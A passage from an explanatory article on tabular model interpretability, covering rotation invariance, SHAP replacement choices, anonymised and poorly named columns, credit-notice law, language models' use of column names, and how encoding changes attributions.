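With more columns, a rotation multiplies every row $x$ by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q=I$, which preserves distances. A learning procedure is rotation-invariant if rotating the training and test rows by the same $Q$ leaves its predictions unchanged.

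Ordinary linear regression has this property. If the weights $w$ fit the original rows, the weights $Qw$ fit the rotated rows equally well, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx)=w\cdot x$. A standard neural network behaves much the same way because its first layer also takes weighted sums of all the columns, and its random starting weights favour no direction.

A decision tree is different because it tests one column at a time, for example whether age is above 1. In the rotated table, that test becomes whether $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ is above 1, and its boundary is a diagonal line. A tree can only approximate that line with a staircase of many tests on $u$ or $v$ alone.

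Rotation invariance is a disadvantage when many columns are irrelevant. A tree can ignore an irrelevant column by never splitting on it. A rotation-invariant procedure can't favor the original columns over other directions in the data, so it has to learn from the data which directions matter. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training examples such a procedure needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

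Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested whether this matters on real tables. In their comparison on 45 datasets, with roughly 400 rounds of tuning per dataset, models built from decision trees had beaten neural networks. For the rotation experiment, they used their 15 classification tables with only numerical columns, which had 5 to 54 columns and at most 10,000 training rows. They reshaped every column to follow a bell curve, then rotated the tables at random.

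The rotation reversed the order of the models. A Resnet, a fairly standard neural network, performed as well as before, while the tree-based models fell below the neural networks. The FT Transformer, a network that first processes each column separately, fell below the Resnet. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the rotation hurt performance less, as Ng's theorem would suggest.

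Researchers have since begun comparing trees with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table with some labelled rows, these models predict the remaining labels without further training. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that they now match or surpass specialised models. The 2022 ranking is therefore out of date, but the effect of rotation remains.

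An early example is the first version of TabPFN. *TabPFN* (2022) rotated numerical tables from a standard collection, and the model lost a little accuracy, while LightGBM, a tree-based model, lost the most and a plain neural network lost none. Qiao, Ma and colleagues measured the effect on a newer model, TabICLv2, in *RoFE* (2026). They rotated eight numerical tables from Grinsztajn and colleagues' collection and image embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers that another network computes from pictures. In each case they averaged the predictions from four random rotations. The table gives the change in AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

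| Labelled rows per class | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tables of measured quantities | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Image embeddings, 24 tasks | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The losses on tables are small, and with 10 labelled rows per class the 95 per cent interval only just excludes zero. I would not read much into the gains on embeddings either, because averaging four runs helps by itself. In a related comparison by Qiao and colleagues, four rotations beat one by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The important difference is that mixing the columns of a table does harm and mixing the entries of an embedding does not.

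Reordering columns changes a table much less than mixing them, because every column stays intact. Biloš and colleagues found that Mitra, a model that cannot represent column order, reaches 86.0 per cent accuracy on 49 datasets, about the same as TabPFNv2 (85.4) and TabICLv2 (86.4). They also found that removing the parts of those two models that encode column positions made their predictions independent of certain reorderings without reducing accuracy. So a table's columns matter individually, but their order hardly does. A person looking at a photograph relies on the order of the pixels rather than on individual ones, and can't recognise the picture once they are shuffled.

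All this shows that mixing columns destroys information, or at least makes it harder for a model to recover. It isn't evidence that people understand the columns, because a column called V14 can be just as useful to these models as one called "income". Grinsztajn and colleagues kept some tables with hidden column names, provided the columns clearly held different kinds of quantities. TabPFN v2 doesn't need names either. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) reports that the model tells columns apart by adding a random vector to each.

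Good performance on a table of pixels does not make the pixels meaningful. Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, gave TabPFN v3 handwritten digits and small photographs without telling it which pixels were neighbours. In some cases it was about as accurate as methods designed for the task.

Still, there is probably a reason why the same features help both models and readers. People who design a table tend to record quantities that they expect to matter separately, such as age and blood pressure. Attributions also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a model's score is the rescaled age. For the patient at (1, 0), SHAP assigns 1 point to age and 0 to weight. In the rotated table, it assigns half a point each to $u$ and $v$. Both lists are correct and add up to 1, but only the first shows the doctor that the model ignores weight.

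### Impossible rows

Replacing a value with one from another row works well if the columns are independent. According to *TabPFN*, the correlation between features in real tables ranges from none to very high. The income table that Ghorbani and colleagues use records level of education twice, as a category ("education") and as a number ("education-num"). An explainer that replaces only the category can produce a row that pairs a doctorate with the education number of someone who left school at sixteen.

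The same thing happens with permutation importance, a popular way to rank columns without local attributions. It shuffles one column's values across the test rows and measures how much worse the model performs. If the model uses both education columns, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so the ranking can understate how much education matters.

The plain and conditional averages from the loan example deal with such rows differently. Researchers call them marginal and conditional replacement. With $x_S$ for the values that the explainer keeps and $X_R$ for the replacements, they are

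$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_R)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

A small example shows what each does. Two yes-or-no columns record whether a person has a degree and whether they had at least 16 years of schooling. Half the population has both and half has neither. Three models predict income in thousands of dollars above some minimum:

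- Model A adds 10 for a degree and ignores schooling.
- Model B adds 10 for the schooling and ignores the degree.
- Model C works like A, but adds another 20 for a degree without the schooling, a combination that never occurs.

All three make the same prediction for each person in the population. For a person with both, the prediction is 10 and the average is 5, so the attributions have to add up to the difference, 5.

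| Model and replacement | Degree | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 5 | 0 |
| B, marginal | 0 | 5 |
| C, marginal | 10 | −5 |
| A, B or C, conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Marginal replacement correctly separates A from B. But it also gives C a strange explanation, in which long schooling reduces income, because of 20 points that no real person will ever receive. The method keeps the degree and draws the schooling from the population. Half the resulting people are impossible and score 30, which raises the average to 20. Restoring the actual schooling lowers the score to 10, so the method attributes a 10-point reduction to schooling. Real models can easily behave like C because their training data contain no impossible rows and so do little to constrain predictions for them.

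Conditional replacement never runs the model on such people, so C's odd behaviour has no effect. The drawback is that it gives schooling 2.5 points in model A, which doesn't use schooling. You can infer from someone's 16 years of schooling that they have a degree, and the attribution includes this indirect information.

Which rule is better depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses a column needs marginal replacement, which always gives an unused column a value of zero. Someone who wants to know how much a fact about a person reveals about their score needs conditional replacement. If the table includes ethnicity but the model uses only postcodes, marginal replacement gives ethnicity zero, while conditional replacement may give it a large value. That value could be a useful warning about discrimination, but it doesn't mean that the model uses ethnicity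 directly.

Conditional replacement is also much harder to compute. A table with 20 columns may contain nobody else who matches an applicant on ten of them, so the explainer has to estimate the values such people would have in the other ten. This requires a second model, trained on the relations between columns, and its errors end up in the attributions.

Sometimes it's better to avoid the choice by replacing overlapping columns together. If degree and schooling form a single unit called "education", it gets 5 points for all three models under either rule. Ghorbani and colleagues find candidates for joining by training a large collection of decision trees and recording which columns appear near each other in the trees' chains of questions. Columns that appear near the same other columns are nearly interchangeable for predicting the outcome, and the method draws them as arrows pointing in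 similar directions. On the income table, it rates the two education columns as similar. If they are joined, the reader no longer learns which one the model uses, though for most purposes that hardly matters.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so strong correlation is normal in images. Marginal replacement of scattered pixels produces a speckled picture unlike any photograph. With conditional replacement of one pixel, the surrounding pixels nearly determine the new value, so it looks almost the same as the original and the score barely moves.

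## What is lost when columns have no names, or names the reader cannot follow?

A table with unnamed columns still has most of the advantages of tables over pixels, but only the people who made the table know what the columns mean.

Renaming the loan model's columns changed neither its predictions nor their SHAP values. The same is true of any conventional model, such as a decision tree or an ordinary neural network, because it receives each row as a list of numbers without headings. Missing or unclear names therefore affect only the people who read the explanation.

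### Twenty-eight columns called V

Researchers often test fraud detection on a table of 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The payment company Worldline and a research group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles released the table, but for confidentiality they left only the time and amount of each payment in their original form. The other 28 input columns, V1 to V28, are principal components, each a weighted sum of the original columns. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from payment to payment, and each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with those before it.

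Suppose SHAP ranks V14 as the most important column for a fraud model. Without column names, an engineer can still drop low-ranked columns, notice that V14's attributions have doubled since last week, and look for faults visible in the numbers alone, such as a column that matches the fraud label almost perfectly. She also doesn't have to deal with near-duplicates like the two education columns in the income table, because the components are uncorrelated.

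But she can't tell what the change in V14 means. She may need a new model because thieves have found a new method, or she may just need to call a supplier that has started recording the same payments differently.

The two columns that kept their names are much more useful. "Time" is the number of seconds since the first payment in the file. If a model relies heavily on it, an analyst can ask whether the model has learned that fraud is more common at night, which could help with future payments, or has memorised when a few frauds happened during the two days the file covers. An investigator who knows that thieves often test a stolen card with a small purchase can judge whether the attribution for "Amount" makes sense, but she can't judge whether a V14 of −5 should look suspicious.

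The bank still has the original columns and the weights, so V14 is anonymous only to outsiders. It has reason to keep the weights secret, because anyone with all of them could turn the components back into the original data. Two of the 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed found that uninterpretable features may be preferable where privacy is important. Giving up interpretability for privacy is reasonable in a public research dataset, but much harder to defend when the outsider is the person whose payment the bank has blocked.

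### Translating a component back

A loan model with two columns shows what the weights are worth. The columns are income and debt, both standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The applicant has an income of −1 and a debt of +1. Someone replaces the columns with two components:

$$V_1=\frac{\text{income}+\text{debt}}{\sqrt2}=0,\qquad V_2=\frac{\text{income}-\text{debt}}{\sqrt2}=-\sqrt2\approx-1.41.$$

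The model computes income minus debt, which equals $\sqrt2\,V_2$. Its output is −2 for this applicant and 0 for the average applicant. SHAP therefore assigns −2 to $V_2$ and 0 to $V_1$.

Anyone who knows the transform can substitute it into the model. Since $\sqrt2\,V_2=\text{income}-\text{debt}$, the −2 consists of −1 for income and −1 for debt. The same substitution works for any linear model. If the components are $c=Qx$ and the model computes $w\cdot c$, then

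$$w\cdot c=w\cdot(Qx)=(Q^\top w)\cdot x ,$$

so $Q^\top w$ holds the weights of the original columns, and the SHAP values for the named columns follow from them as in the flu example.

The translation also requires the applicant's own data. These three applicants get identical explanations in terms of components but need different advice:

| Income | Debt | V1 | V2 | SHAP for income | SHAP for debt |
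|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The columns headed V1 and V2 hold SHAP values. The second applicant has a low income and ordinary debts, while the third has an ordinary income and large debts. The feature V1 has a different value for each of the three applicants, so it could be used to tell them apart, but its SHAP value is always zero because the model ignores it.

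Splitting the components' attributions is not enough for non-linear models. Suppose a model subtracts 2 points if V2 is below −1 and otherwise does nothing. An applicant with an income of −1.5 and a debt of +0.5 has a V2 of −1.41 and loses the 2 points. Income accounts for three quarters of that V2, so a proportional split would assign −1.5 points to income and −0.5 points to debt.

The correct attributions are −2 for income and 0 for debt. With average debt, the applicant's V2 would be −1.06, still low enough to lose the points. With average income, it would be −0.35, and the applicant would lose nothing. Debt therefore makes no difference, whichever feature is added first.

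To attribute a prediction correctly to the original columns, the explainer has to run again on the model combined with the transform. If $T$ turns the original columns into components and $f$ is the model, SHAP should explain $f(T(x))$ by switching the entries of $x$ on and off. This works without retraining the model or reversing $T$, even if the bank threw away some of the components, but the people who downloaded the card data can't do it because they don't have $T$.

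### Advice that an applicant can follow

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, which researchers call recourse. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0, and the first applicant in the table asks for a counterfactual explanation. An explainer that changes as few columns as possible would return "raise V2 by 1.41 and leave V1 alone", which she can't act on because the name V2 doesn't tell her what to change.

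Translating the advice makes it readable but still awkward, because raising V2 while V1 stays fixed means raising income by 1 and reducing debt by 1 at the same time. She could also get the loan by only reducing her debt by 2 or only raising her income by 2. Each of these plans changes both V1 and V2, so a search limited to changing a single component misses them. As with attributions, it is better to repeat the search on the named columns than to translate its result.

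Names don't guarantee useful recourse. An applicant can't follow advice to lower her age, and paying off debt won't help if the model uses the debt she had when she applied. But if she knows the names, she can at least recognise that such advice is useless.

### Names that confuse their readers

Zytek and colleagues drew on five projects, in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In each project, they say, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to making the model useful, even though the columns had names.

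The child welfare project is the most striking example because social workers struggled with features that people had selected by hand and described in ordinary language. The social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A linear model computed the score from more than 400 features. In a series of user studies, the social workers saw how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. For example, one label read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and one expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for two parents would significantly lower a child's risk.

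In the surgery project, Zytek and colleagues worked to predict complications with six clinicians who had an average of 17.5 years of experience. The researchers found it difficult to simply give the clinicians SHAP explanations, partly because summaries such as a patient's average pulse were harder to interpret than the pulse recording itself. The satellite experts wanted to know which sensor values were real, because software had filled gaps in the data.

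From these experiences Zytek and colleagues derived a list of properties that readers may need. They treat readability as the minimum.

| Property | What it requires | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the reader knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing the reader would naturally use | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real quantity the reader can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
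| Meaningful | A reason to expect a link with the outcome | Missing birth dates that lower the risk |
| Trackable | A clear link to the original data | A filled-in value that looks like a measurement |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the value | "Test grade over time", without a formula |

Principal components are unreadable on this account unless somebody explains which input columns they came from. For V2 in the loan example, "income minus debt, rescaled" would be enough. A component that mixes 30 columns would formally count as readable if the bank published a full list of weights, but hardly anyone could understand the component or reason about it.

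The properties a feature needs also depend on what the reader wants to do. A social worker, for instance, wants "infant" or "toddler" rather than the standardised age that a developer may prefer. Sometimes a more abstract feature is best. In online education, instructors found "participation" more useful than separate counts of videos and homework attempts, provided they could see how it was calculated.

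This evidence comes from researchers describing their own projects, and Zytek and colleagues don't present the list as complete. Only one paper in their review had directly measured the interpretability of features with a user study, in which 35 people received a feature's definition and had to calculate its value for new data. That measures whether a feature is simulatable, but a person can calculate the logarithm of humidity without knowing what it has to do with the forecast.

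### Measuring how well people understand a column

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for people to rate how understandable features are. Their example is a loan refusal that cites the applicant's "income" and "character". Both are ordinary words, but only "income" has a clear meaning as a column. The questionnaire asks whether people think they know what a feature means and how it was measured, and whether they see why it would help to predict the outcome. The version for numerical features has 8 statements, and the version for categorical features has 9.

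Rossberg and colleagues interviewed experts, held two focus groups and ran a pilot with 89 people, then used data from 1,440 participants to refine and validate the scale. This was a careful way to check that the statements measure something consistent. But the scores are self-reported, and someone may feel sure they understand "income" while taking it to mean income after tax, when the bank used income before tax.

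The same group then tested whether choosing columns by their scores improves explanations (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*). They used two public tables. One records a telephone company's customers and whether they left, and the other records people's body measurements and whether they smoke. About 30 people rated each column.

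For each table, the researchers trained two random forests, one on the five most informative columns and the other on the five best-understood columns from a shortlist of eight or nine informative ones. In the medical table, the second forest used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and "Gtp", a liver enzyme. SHAP was used to calculate each column's contribution to a prediction, and a simple template turned the contributions into written explanations, for example that a customer will probably leave because the contract runs from month to month.

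The choice hardly affected accuracy. In the medical table, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) was 75.5 per cent with the better-understood columns and 75.4 per cent with the most informative ones. Using only five columns seems to have lowered accuracy much more, since forests with all 24 averaged 83.1 per cent.

Sixty people saw pairs of explanations for the same case and picked the one they understood better. Another 59 rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50.

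| | Telephone customers | Medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of preferring the better-understood columns | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| 95% interval | 55.3–72.8% | 59.3–81.3% |
| Advantage in separate ratings, in points | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| p-value for the ratings | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The preferences are clear, but the differences in ratings are not statistically significant. A direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, especially since some people gave consistently higher ratings than others. The two sets of columns also overlapped, sharing two of five columns in the telephone models and three of five in the medical models. Even so, an advantage of 0.08 points on a 40-point range is close to zero. The experiment supports only the conclusion that people prefer explanations with familiar columns when they see both versions side by side. It didn't test whether they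 understood either version.

Every column in the experiment had a name, so the results don't measure how much a reader loses when "age" becomes "V2". That loss should be much larger than the loss when "age" becomes "serum creatinine", because a reader can look up serum creatinine but not V2.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The law sometimes requires lenders to name the factors behind a decision. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

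The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without saying that the residence was too short. The lender must give "age of automobile" if that was the actual reason, although the applicant may not see how a car's age relates to credit. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, the notice has to be readable, but its factors don't have to be meaningful.

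The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons that closely resemble SHAP. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. If the score is a plain sum of points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the population average as the baseline. Another method compares the applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

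The two methods can give different results. Compared with all applicants, the first applicant in the earlier table loses 1 point each for income and debt. If applicants who barely passed average −0.5 on both income and debt, then compared with them she loses 0.5 points for income and 1.5 for debt, so debt becomes the main reason. The commentary accepts either method, and both need only the columns and their names.

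A notice that gave "V2" as the reason would be hard to reconcile with these rules, since "V2" doesn't describe a factor. "Income relative to debt" would be an accurate reason for the toy model. For a component that mixes 30 columns, the lender would probably have to run the explainer on the original columns and report the largest contributions. The commentary doesn't discuss this case. It was clearly written for scorecards, where each factor already has a name.

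The CFPB used to offer more specific guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, as summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it held that lenders could not excuse missing reasons by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons weren't specific and accurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

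The CFPB's July 2026 manual for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, still requires lenders to give the specific principal reason or disclose the right to ask for it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule it issued in April 2026 covers unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. Lenders have therefore lost official advice on how the duty to give reasons applies to opaque models, but they are not exempt from that duty when they use such models.

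From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to give them a way to correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Showing a customer 28 components would defeat the purpose, because she could tell if her income was wrong but not if the value of V14 was.

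Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't mention features or attributions, and an organisation could satisfy it without SHAP. But a list of unnamed components is unlikely to count as clear or meaningful to the person who receives it.

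### Models that read the names

Language models are an exception to the rule that renaming columns changes nothing. They receive a row as text, for instance "income: 30,000; debt: 12,000", so the names are part of the input. A model trained on text about lending can infer that debt counts against an applicant before it is given any examples.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much column names help language models make predictions. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, rows from 20 scientific tables and asked them to predict a number for new rows. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Adding the names raised the median R² by 0.343 when the prompt contained five solved examples, but by only 0.04 when it contained 100, because the models could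 then infer most of the pattern from the numbers alone.

The names have to belong to the right columns. With five examples, Ma and colleagues found these changes compared with prompts without names:

| Names in the prompt | Change in median R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, with the values rescaled | +0.234 |
| Correct names, shuffled among the columns | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

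Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of the names separately from that of the numbers. How far a beam bends depends much more on its depth than on its width. They gave the models five solved examples in which depth and width were always equal, so the examples couldn't show which mattered more, and then asked for predictions with unequal values. With the correct names, the models tended to treat depth as more important. When the researchers swapped the two names, the predicted relation often reversed as well. Across 25 tasks of this kind, it reversed in 68.6 per cent of 2,500 comparisons. With neutral descriptions, the models showed no preference overall.

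Examples that contradict the column names gradually weaken the names' influence, but how much varies widely between models. On a scale where 0 means the names have no effect and 1 means the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.81. Relying heavily on names helps when the names are right and there are few examples, but it is dangerous when somebody has mislabelled a column.

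Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Correctness* that tests with shuffled column names can exaggerate the benefit of real ones. A model may do badly because the shuffled names mislead it, even if correct names never helped. The researchers therefore compared real names with neutral labels in TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables, and measured AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. On a table of credit applicants, shuffling the names lowered AUROC by 0.066, but real names scored 0.003 lower than neutral labels. Averaged over nine tables, real names scored 0.088 higher than neutral labels, but the gain shrank to 0.007 as the number of labelled examples rose to 512.

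In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, removing the column names also changed the format of the prompt. They repeated the comparison in a standard format, where both versions identified every column by a code and gave the target's name and units. The column names still added 0.305, so the change of format can't account for most of the gain. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, removed the column names and the task description together. The language models' accuracy fell substantially, but the test can't show how much of the fall was due to the names.

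The first stage of Qiu and colleagues' own method depends entirely on column names. A language model receives the names and types of the columns, without any rows, and writes rules such as "age is at least 20". The method then uses a small set of labelled rows to arrange the rules in a decision tree. For columns named V1 to V28, the language model would have no basis for choosing any rule.

Other models that use names depend on them less. *Data Language Models* (2026) reports that removing column names lowered AUROC by 0.071 for TabuLa-8B and 0.075 for ConTextTab, two earlier models, but by only 0.012 for the paper's own model, Schema-1. In *Tabular Incremental Inference* (2026), replacing names with random strings reduced another model's performance by about 2 per cent on each of two tables.

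When a language model reads the table, anonymising the columns can change the predictions that a post-hoc explanation has to account for. Swapping the headings misleads the reader of a conventional model's explanation without affecting the model, but it can change a language model's predictions as well. SHAP in its usual form would not show that the names were responsible, because it replaces the values and leaves the names in place. To measure the effect of a name, the explainer has to treat it as a separate unit, for example by replacing "income" with "column 1" while keeping the value of 30,000.

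## Does the explanation change when the same facts are encoded differently?

Even when every column has a clear name, the attributions depend on how the facts are encoded as columns. Most models accept only numbers, and the values in a column such as occupation have no natural order. Engineers therefore often use one-hot encoding, which replaces the column with a yes-or-no indicator column for each value. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), this turned a census table's 12 columns into 106, and an explainer run on the indicators would have given occupation 15 separate attributions.

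### Two columns for one debt

Suppose the bank replaces the loan model's "high debt" column with two indicators, "debt high" and "debt low". Every applicant has a 1 in one and a 0 in the other. The model now counts debt as high only if "debt high" is 1 and "debt low" is 0, so every real applicant gets the same score as before.

SHAP starts from the applicant with neither problem and switches to the values of the applicant with both, one column at a time. With three columns there are six orders:

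| Order of joining | Debt high | Debt low | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, missed | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Low, high, missed | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Missed, high, low | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Missed, low, high | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| High, missed, low | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Low, missed, high | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |

With a single debt column, the values were 3 for debt and 2 for the missed payment. With two, debt's total rises to 10/3 and the missed payment falls to 5/3, although nobody changed the missed-payment column. The explanation now lists three equally important columns, so neither debt column ranks above the missed payment.

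The change comes from the 2 extra points for having both problems. The missed payment gets credit for them only when it is added last, which happens in half of the orders with two columns but only a third with three.

Along the way, SHAP scores impossible applicants, whose debt is both high and low, or neither. The attributions therefore depend on how the model treats them, even though these versions agree on every real applicant:

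| When the model counts debt as high | Debt high | Debt low | Debt in total | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Debt high" is 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| "Debt high" is 1 and "debt low" is 0 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| "Debt high" is 1 or "debt low" is 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 7/3 |

With the last version, the missed payment comes first in the ranking. Counterfactual explanations can go wrong in the same way. Under the middle version, changing "debt low" to 1 while leaving "debt high" at 1 cuts the score from 5 to 1, so the applicant would be told that she can get the loan by having low debt and high debt at the same time.

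Conditional replacement avoids the impossible applicants, but its explanation still changes with the encoding. If the four types of real applicant are equally common, it gives the single debt column 1.75 points and the missed payment 1.25. With two indicators, each debt column gets 5/6 of a point and the missed payment gets 4/3, whichever version of the model the bank uses. Each indicator determines the other, so the two split the credit for debt and each ranks below the missed payment.

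Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, explain why this happens in general. Each indicator counts as a separate player in the Shapley calculation, so adding indicators can change the Shapley value of every column in the model. In a simulation with three numerical columns and one column with three categories, they plotted a case where even the sign of an attribution depended on whether they used an indicator for every category or left one out, as statisticians often do.

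Some changes of encoding don't have this effect. Amoukou and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible transformation of a single column, such as converting pounds to dollars or taking a logarithm, doesn't change the column's Shapley value if the model's predictions stay the same. The number of columns is the same as before, and each still carries the same information.

### Ages in ranges and merged races

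Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much ordinary encoding choices matter on real data. They used two tables of 2018 census data from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and 8 columns, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The other has 25,524 people and 16 columns, and the task is to predict whether a person has public health insurance. They encoded all categories as indicator columns and trained XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees.

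First they grouped age into ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and trained a new model on each version. On the income table, age became more important as the number of ranges grew, presumably because a model can make more use of finer ranges. For some people, age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking. Where it had ranked first, it often fell three to five places. In a table with 8 columns, a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists the one-hot indicators separately, so the encoding accounts for part of the size of these moves.

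Hwang and colleagues then merged racial categories. The original encoding distinguished White, Black, Asian and Other, and some of the alternatives separated one group from everyone else. On the income table, every such split lowered the average SHAP value of race, which they calculated by adding up the values of its indicators. When the split separated Asian people from everyone else, race ranked first for far fewer people, but its average value for those people was higher than before.

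A model that receives White and Black people as one category can't use that column to treat them differently, so a low SHAP attribution for race is correct. This doesn't show that the model treats the two groups alike, because other columns, such as place of birth, may stand in for race.

In the second, more worrying part of the study, Hwang and colleagues imagine a vendor that wants to use age in its decisions but hide this from an auditor. The auditor can run the model and SHAP, but receives the data only after the vendor has prepared them. The vendor searches for age-range boundaries that push age as far down SHAP's ranking as possible. In the experiments, a search procedure called Bayesian optimisation tried 300 sets of boundaries between the ages of 17 and 94.

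The new explanations must still match the vendor's decisions to look credible. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured the percentage of people whose attributions still add up to the model's original decision, and required the search to score at least as high on this measure as equal-width ranges do.

| Encoding shown to the auditor | Income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2 ranges | 88.6% | 94.4% |
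| Age in 7 ranges | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White and Black merged, Asian and Other merged | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The search generally pushed age further down the ranking than equal-width ranges did, but its advantage over the original encoding shrank as the number of ranges grew. With two age ranges on the income table, about 11 per cent of explanations add up to the wrong decision, which an auditor who checks the totals should notice. Merging races is harder to detect. On the insurance table, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98 per cent of the explanations still matched the decisions.

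### Did the explanation change, or the model's input?

In these experiments, "the explanation changed" can mean several things:

| What somebody does | Effect on predictions for real people |
|---|---|
| Splits a column into indicators and adapts the model to match | None |
| Gives an existing model rounded ages | Some predictions change |
| Trains a new model on rounded ages | The new model may differ anywhere |

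Only the first row isolates the explanation, which is why the loan example is useful despite its size. Hwang and colleagues' first experiments belong in the last row, because in their formal definition the model always trains on the altered column. Their description of the attack would put it in the middle row, since it keeps a model trained on exact ages and changes only the explainer's input. Explanations based on rounded ages misrepresent the vendor's model if it uses exact ages in its real decisions, but not if it receives only ranges.

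Patel examined the middle case more closely, and showed what SHAP explains when an existing model receives rounded ages. Rounding the ages before or after SHAP fills in the background values produces the same test rows. If $q$ rounds the age, $f$ is the model, $x$ the person and $B$ the background, then

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\mathrm{SHAP}\bigl(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)\bigr).$$

Splitting age into three ranges of equal width replaces every age below about 41 with 29.2. A 20-year-old therefore receives the explanation for a 29-year-old, relative to a population with only three different ages.

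To measure the effect of encoding, Patel trained a random forest on 1994 census data and, without changing the model, explained its predictions for each of 120 people. Patel also ran SHAP repeatedly on the same inputs and counted a change in the attribution for age as large only if it exceeded 95 per cent of the differences between those runs.

| Equal ranges for age | People whose predicted class changes | Large change for age, same predicted class |
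|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 52% |

An engineer who checked only accuracy would have noticed almost no difference, because the model's AUROC was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.910. The changes in the explanation were large only compared with SHAP's own variation, which was tiny. With three age ranges, the typical change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability.

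The rankings hardly moved either. In every version, the typical person's three most important columns stayed the same. That looks very different from the moves of 20 places in Hwang and colleagues' study, but Patel ranked the 12 original columns rather than their indicators, kept the model fixed and reported typical changes instead of extreme ones. Patel's study covers one column, one table and one kind of model, so it can't show how often rankings change, but it suggests that rounding changes a shortlist of the most important columns less than it changes the exact numbers.

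### How LIME rewrites a table

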